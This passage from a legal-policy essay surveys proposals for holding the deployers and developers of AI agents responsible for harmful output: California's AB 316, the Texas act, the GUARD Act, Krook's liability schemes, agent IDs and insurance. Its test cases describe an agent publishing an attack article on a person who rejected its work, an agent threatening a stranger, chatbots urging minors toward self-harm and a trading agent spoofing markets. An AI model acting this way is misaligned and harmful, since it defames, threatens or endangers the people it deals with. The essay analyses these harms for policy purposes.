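| Recklessness | The deployer knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of this kind of message and took it anyway | Deployers who had seen their agent do something similar, or who ignored specific warnings | Victims get nothing if nobody noticed the risk, and deployers have a reason not to look | **Criminal:** threats in the United States. **Civil:** defamation of public figures, under the stricter actual malice test |
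| Negligence | The deployer owed a duty, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and caused harm that the law compensates | Also deployers who never thought about the risk or skipped a cheap precaution | Nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable care, and fear of lawsuits may suppress true statements | **Civil:** defamation of private people in most American states |
| Strict liability | The defendant is legally responsible for an unlawful statement, or for a defective product that caused a listed kind of damage | Also deployers and developers who took every reasonable precaution | Useful services may close, and criminal penalties would fall on blameless people | **Civil:** German orders to stop making a false statement, and claims under the EU directive |

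## Proposals for making deployers answer

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed many ways to hold someone responsible for what an agent does. Some proposals would change the standard of fault, while others would change which excuses a defendant may use, how an agent must behave, or how easily a victim can find out who ran it.

Two cases show how far each proposal would reach. The first is MJ Rathbun's anonymous deployer, assuming their account is true. The second is a hypothetical company that runs agents for its customers and is easy to find. After several million harmless messages, one of its agents tells a stranger that it will burn her house down, and nobody at the company reads the message.

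### Removing a defence in California

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its rules required him to ask before travelling. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt $812.02.

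California has banned a similar argument. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the *California Civil Code*, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Children's groups, trade unions and consumer lawyers supported the bill, and the state Assembly passed it by 70 votes to one. The bill was a precaution, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no example of a defendant who had used the argument successfully.

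The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, feared that judges would exclude all evidence about an AI system's behavior, even evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The state Senate responded with an amendment that lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the resulting ban "narrow but targeted". The ban may be difficult to apply, because defendants can't argue that the agent acted by itself but can argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do, and a good lawyer will use the second argument to make many of the same points as the first.

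The ban doesn't apply to prosecutions. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, describes it as a limit on "civil defendants". Extending it to criminal cases would achieve little, because a deployer accused of making a threat doesn't need to cite the agent's autonomy as an excuse. The prosecution has to prove that the deployer was at least reckless, and evidence that they neither wrote nor expected the message is directly relevant to whether they were. A law that kept such evidence from the jury could relieve the state of proving intent, which was the Supreme Court's objection in *Sandstrom*.

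If Shambaugh sued under California law, MJ Rathbun's deployer could not blame the agent. Shambaugh would still have to find the deployer and prove they were at fault. The woman the company's agent threatened would know whom to sue, but she would have to prove that the company owed her a duty and had been careless.

### Requiring intent in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act also took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and the penalties are civil, reaching $200,000 for a violation that the defendant cannot fix. The attorney general must first give the defendant 60 days to fix the violation, and a defendant who does so pays no penalty.

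An earlier bill by the same legislator, Giovanni Capriglione, would have required companies to take reasonable care with high-risk systems. The Act as passed dropped most of those duties, which reassured businesses that they would not be penalized for an honest mistake. An obvious objection is that intent is very hard to prove. Someone who builds a system to incite crimes may also already be guilty of solicitation. The Act still adds to existing law because the attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose and safeguards, and needs to prove a violation only to the civil standard.

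It would not apply to either test case. MJ Rathbun's article didn't urge anyone to commit a crime, and the company didn't want its agent to threaten or incite anybody. Jonathan Hall's proposed British offence, which covers programs designed to stir up hatred, would exclude them for the same reason.

### Recklessness in the GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would create a crime that requires only recklessness. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025 with support from both parties. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office. The committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on 11 May.

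The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) would make it a crime to make a chatbot publicly available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it engages in certain conduct with minors. One offence covers sexually explicit conduct, and the other covers a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to kill or injure themselves, or to commit homicide or imminent violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000 and no prison sentence.

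The committee narrowed the bill. The original violence offence applied to designers and developers as well as people who made a chatbot available, and it covered a chatbot that "encourages" or "promotes" violence to a user of any age. The original sexual offence required only that the chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors, so a company could have been guilty even if no child had seen the chatbot's output. The committee removed all of this wording but raised the maximum fine from $100,000.

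The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties groups had criticised the bill's language as too broad. The amendments partly address that criticism, because "solicits" and "induces" are closer than "promotes" to the kind of speech that the Supreme Court left unprotected in *Hansen*.

The bill's main attraction for prosecutors is that they would not have to prove the defendant was aware of what the chatbot told a particular child. The crime is making the chatbot available while aware of what it does. A company that had seen test results showing its chatbot talking teenagers into self-harm could be guilty even if nobody there had read a real conversation.

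The same wording could be harsh on a careful company. Suppose a company learns that, in ten million conversations, its chatbot has encouraged one child to self-harm. It fixes what it can and keeps the service running. On a literal reading, the company now knows that its chatbot does this, and the offence has no exception for a company that took every reasonable precaution. A court could avoid that result by deciding that "solicits" describes a regular pattern rather than one failure, but a defence added by Congress would be safer.

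The bill would not cover either test case, since neither message solicited a minor to do anything. If Congress created a similar offence for agents that threaten people, the company's liability would depend on whether one threat in several million messages counts as something the agent "does". MJ Rathbun's deployer would not be liable even under that law, because the agent made no threat.

Most state proposals rely on civil enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. One of them, Michigan's Senate Bill 760, has passed one chamber and would let the attorney general and private individuals sue. Tennessee legislators introduced a much more severe bill for the 2026 session. The original version would have made it a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder, to knowingly train an AI system to encourage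 suicide or criminal homicide. That offence was aimed at developers, and a deployer who only wrote a personality file might not have "trained" anything.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that companies would struggle to follow so many state laws, and that the laws might not protect children. She prefers industry standards, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A national law could remove the inconsistencies between states. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, it might displace the Texas Act, while California could argue that its ban on one defence is an ordinary rule of civil procedure.

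Hawley went further at a hearing on 30 September 2026, calling for a law to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this stance as at odds with the White House and much of his party. A law aimed at technology companies would fit the company in the test case much better than a hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's deployer.

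### Lowering the mental state for existing crimes

Legislatures could also change existing offences, as Peterson and Nolette suggest in the Mondaq article about the hospital's billing agent. They also describe a trading firm that tells its agent to obey securities law. Unknown to the firm, the agent's training material includes a version of the US Code from before Congress expressly banned "spoofing" in 2010. Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it repeatedly. The offence requires knowledge, which nobody at the firm had.

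In the near term, Peterson and Nolette expect the government to rely on civil statutes, some of which double or triple damages. Later, legislatures could lower the mental state required for some crimes to gross negligence or negligence, which would bring criminal law closer to the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin favour. Peterson and Nolette also predict that jurors' ideas of "knowingly" and "wilfully" will change as people get used to agents. This seems doubtful if it means that jurors will convict people who knew nothing. Familiarity will make it easier to prove that a deployer knew what agents tend to do, but that is evidence of recklessness, not of knowledge of a particular trade or message.

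Their strictest option is to extend the responsible corporate officer doctrine from food and drug law. In the early 1970s, inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Prosecutors charged its president, John Park, who worked in Philadelphia and said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine. Under the doctrine, an executive with the authority to prevent or correct a violation can be guilty without intending it or knowing about it, unless they were powerless to prevent it.

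Under a similar rule for agents, prosecutors could charge the company's head of safety over the threat. That person could reply that no available filter would have caught one message in several million. The rule would not apply to MJ Rathbun's deployer, who was not a corporate officer, although a new negligence offence might apply.

Both options face a constitutional obstacle when applied to harmful speech. *Smith* ruled out strict criminal liability for booksellers, so a doctrine developed for food and drug safety violations may not extend to speech. *Counterman* rules out convicting someone of making a threat based on negligence alone, unless courts decide that an agent's output isn't protected speech. Congress could more easily use these options for false billing and spoofing. Even there, as Peterson and Nolette acknowledge, due process generally prevents a state from imprisoning someone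 for another's act without proving that the person was personally to blame.

### Dividing duties between developers and users

Krook proposes different rules for each party. He examines five situations with four parties in each, and finds that a party is clearly liable in only one of the 20 outcomes and escapes liability in nine. These counts make the liability gap look bigger than it is, because in five of those nine outcomes the party that escapes is the agent, which matters little if a human is held liable for the crime.

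Krook would hold the person who deploys an agent, whom he calls the user, strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. If everyone knew that agents sometimes publish attacks on people who reject their work, a deployer could not avoid liability by saying that the risk had never occurred to them. This is close to a negligence rule, because a reasonable person also knows what is common knowledge. MJ Rathbun's deployer would have a good defence, since Shambaugh accepts that this kind of attack had not happened before, but someone who deployed the same agent today would have a weaker one.

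Krook also compares releasing an agent to releasing a wild animal, and suggests a law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971. Under that Act, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if they thought it was tame. The keeper of an ordinary dog is strictly liable only if, among other things, they knew about the characteristic that made it dangerous. Krook recognises that an agent with no history of bad behaviour would be like the ordinary dog, so its deployer might escape liability. The Act also provides only for compensation.

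Britain does have a criminal version. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control commits an offence even if they had no reason to think it dangerous. But in *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man whose dog ran out and bit several officers after police broke down his door. The court held that an owner is guilty only if something they did or failed to do contributed to the situation. MJ Rathbun's deployer could hardly use that argument, because they set up the agent and told it to post.

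Another offence Krook proposes would punish users who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. He recognises that this could catch researchers who bypass safeguards to find weaknesses. A legislature could protect them by requiring that the user intend to obtain something unlawful. MJ Rathbun's deployer would not be guilty under either version, because Shambaugh found no trace of jailbreaking.

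For developers, Krook borrows an Australian idea called systems intentionality, under which a court infers a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. He relies on *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case in which the High Court of Australia held that a college had acted unconscionably. The college had removed two safeguards from its enrolment process, then enrolled many students who didn't want its courses or couldn't complete them, and who ended up in debt.

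This approach suits the invented company because it doesn't depend on finding an employee who read the threat. A court would look at how the company tested its agents, filtered their messages and handled complaints. One threat in several million messages, from a company with good safeguards, would be poor evidence of a reckless system, but a decision to switch off the filter because it slowed the agents down would be much stronger evidence. Krook accepts that using this approach for AI companies would require changes to civil and criminal law. He would reserve strict criminal liability for developers whose agents cause large-scale harm, such as by helping with a biological attack, so the company would not face it over one threat.

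### Offences of deploying without safeguards

A legislature could make the lack of safeguards part of an offence. Britain already does this for some corporate crimes. Since September 2025, large organisations have been criminally liable for failing to prevent fraud if an employee or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew about the fraud.

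This offence doesn't cover an agent acting alone, because it requires a person to have committed fraud. A new offence could apply when an agent sends a message that would be criminal if a person had sent it with the required state of mind, and the deployer had not taken reasonable precautions. Most of the argument in court would be about the precautions. The company could point to its testing and filters, and would probably be acquitted. MJ Rathbun's deployer had taken few precautions to protect other people, and would be at serious risk of conviction if the agent had sent a threat and the police could identify the deployer.

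Deciding what counts as a reasonable precaution is difficult. Many people want a human to approve an agent's important decisions. Krook objects that agents make so many decisions that reviewing them all would severely slow the technology, and that even sending an email can be important if it contains confidential information. Supervisors also tend to trust a system that is usually right. These are good objections to reviewing everything, but a rule could cover only public posts about named people and messages to strangers, and a hobbyist's agent might produce only a few of those a day.

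This kind of offence would also criminalise carelessness, so in the United States it would face the same obstacle under *Counterman*, at least if the penalty depended on what the message said. A rule requiring every deployer to keep a working off switch, whatever the agent writes, would be easier to defend.

### The Law Commission of England and Wales

The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reforming the law of England and Wales, published the discussion paper *AI and the Law* in July 2025. The paper describes how autonomous and opaque systems make it harder to prove causation and mental states, and warns that there may be nobody legally responsible for some harms. It makes no recommendations, but raises legal personality for AI systems as a radical possibility.

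The Commission's next work programme includes reviews of product liability and of automated decisions by public bodies. These reviews may affect who pays compensation, but they are unlikely to settle who has criminal intent when an agent sends a threat.

The Commission's earlier work on self-driving cars offers a more developed model and led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be convicted for how the car drives itself. Instead, a company must take responsibility for the car before it can be authorised. A regulator can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. Prosecutors can prove that someone lied about a safety test much more easily than they can prove what anyone intended a machine to do.

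If a similar system applied to agents, the invented company would answer to a regulator for its safety record and would face prosecution only if it had hidden something. MJ Rathbun's deployer would be guilty of running an agent without authorisation, whatever the agent wrote. That is also the main reason to hesitate, because a licence to run software that publishes articles looks a lot like a licence to publish. Few people object to licensing cars, but that is because a car can kill someone.

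### Deterring the agent

Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor focus on cases in which no human is to blame. In *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn* (2024), they imagine a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designers' best efforts. They accept that nobody, including the agent, deserves punishment, and propose a system of sanctions outside criminal law that would deter the agent without blaming it.

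The idea comes from the economics of crime, in which a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty. Let G be the gain, p the probability of detection and F the penalty. The offence isn't worthwhile if:

p × F > G

Suppose manipulating the market would earn $10,000 and regulators catch one offence in five. A penalty above $50,000 would make the offence unprofitable on average. People often ignore this calculation because they are angry, impulsive or too optimistic. An agent built to maximise profit would act on it, provided its designers made it count the penalty as a cost.

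The theory fits a trading agent better than one that writes. MJ Rathbun kept no tally of profits that a fine could reduce, and a language model doesn't reliably maximise anything that an outsider can measure. Krook adds that a user could avoid a sanction on one instance by opening a new chat, while a sanction on the whole model would affect millions of harmless instances. Nerantzi and Sartor could reply that they want to influence future behaviour, so it doesn't matter which instance is sanctioned. But developers who could make an agent take account of a penalty for threats could probably train it not to make threats, which would be simpler.

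In both test cases, this system would leave every human unpunished unless another law applied. A regulator could at least require the company to build the penalty into its next agent. In the MJ Rathbun case, it isn't clear whom a regulator would instruct, because no single company controlled the agent.

### Agents built to follow the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that developers design agents to obey important laws, including much of criminal law, and to refuse users' orders to break them. The law would give agents duties without necessarily giving them rights. Krook suggests how this could also create duties for people. Developers would have to make their agents law-following, deployers would be strictly liable for running agents that were not, and users would have to avoid illegal agents.

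Many criminal laws depend on what the offender was thinking. An agent can't easily follow a rule against threatening people recklessly if nobody agrees whether it can be reckless. Developers would need a rule about conduct, such as never sending a message that a reasonable person would take as a threat of violence. A rule against defamation would be harder to follow, because an agent may not be able to tell reliably that a claim it invented is false.

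The design would also fail sometimes. The invented company may have trained its agent never to threaten anyone, yet the agent might still send one threat in several million messages. The company might escape strict liability if the test were whether the developer had built the agent to follow the law. But if the agent had to follow the law every time, no deployer could be sure of complying. The duty would be easier to apply to MJ Rathbun's deployer, who could have chosen a certified agent, though a personality file that the agent could rewrite might have invalidated the certification.

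### Finding the deployer

None of these rules helps a victim who cannot find out who ran the agent. Krook warns that investigators might then pursue any human the agent had hired, because they could identify no one else.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving identifiers to individual instances of AI systems. An identifier could link to information about the system and its past incidents. Krook objects that a punished agent could return under a new identifier, but this matters less if the identifier leads to a verified person who is responsible for all their agents. Krook also describes a proposal to group a person's agents into an "algorithmic corporation", which could hold money and pay fines.

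An identifier could keep a deployer's name private unless a victim had enough evidence for a court to unseal it, much as car number plates let the police trace a driver without naming the driver to the public. That would preserve most of the protection that American law gives anonymous speakers. Evasion is a harder problem, because deployers can remove identifiers from software they control, as MJ Rathbun's deployer could have done when running free software on their own machine. The system would therefore work only if sites like GitHub refused agents without an identifier and could recognise agents pretending to be human.

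Compulsory logs, if complete, might let an investigator find an order to attack Shambaugh or confirm that there was none. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing a blog about software.

A deployer who keeps the only copy of the logs can delete it. Providers' records may therefore be more reliable, and courts can order companies to preserve them, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025 during the *New York Times*'s copyright case. MJ Rathbun's deployer used several providers, so an investigator would have to combine records from each. In the invented company's case, an investigator could quickly learn from the logs which agent sent the threat and whether any employee had opened an earlier warning. If no employee had opened it, the logs would not show that anyone was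 reckless.

Insurance deals with compensation, and Mukherjee and Chang describe an ancient version of it. A Roman master could give a slave a fund to trade with, called a *peculium*, and people who dealt with the slave could recover up to its value. If the master had ordered the transaction, he was liable for the full amount. A modern law could require deployers to back each agent with a similar fund or an insurance policy, and leave them fully liable for anything they ordered. Insurers could charge less for agents with good filters, but a deployer who knows the insurer will pay may take less care.

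The company could easily buy such a policy, which would compensate the woman if she had a legal claim. A hobbyist who wanted to stay anonymous probably wouldn't buy one. Britain faces the same problem with drivers, so insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. If the companies that sell access to models financed a similar fund, it could pay Shambaugh for any proven loss without anyone finding the deployer, but it could not take down the article or stop the agent.
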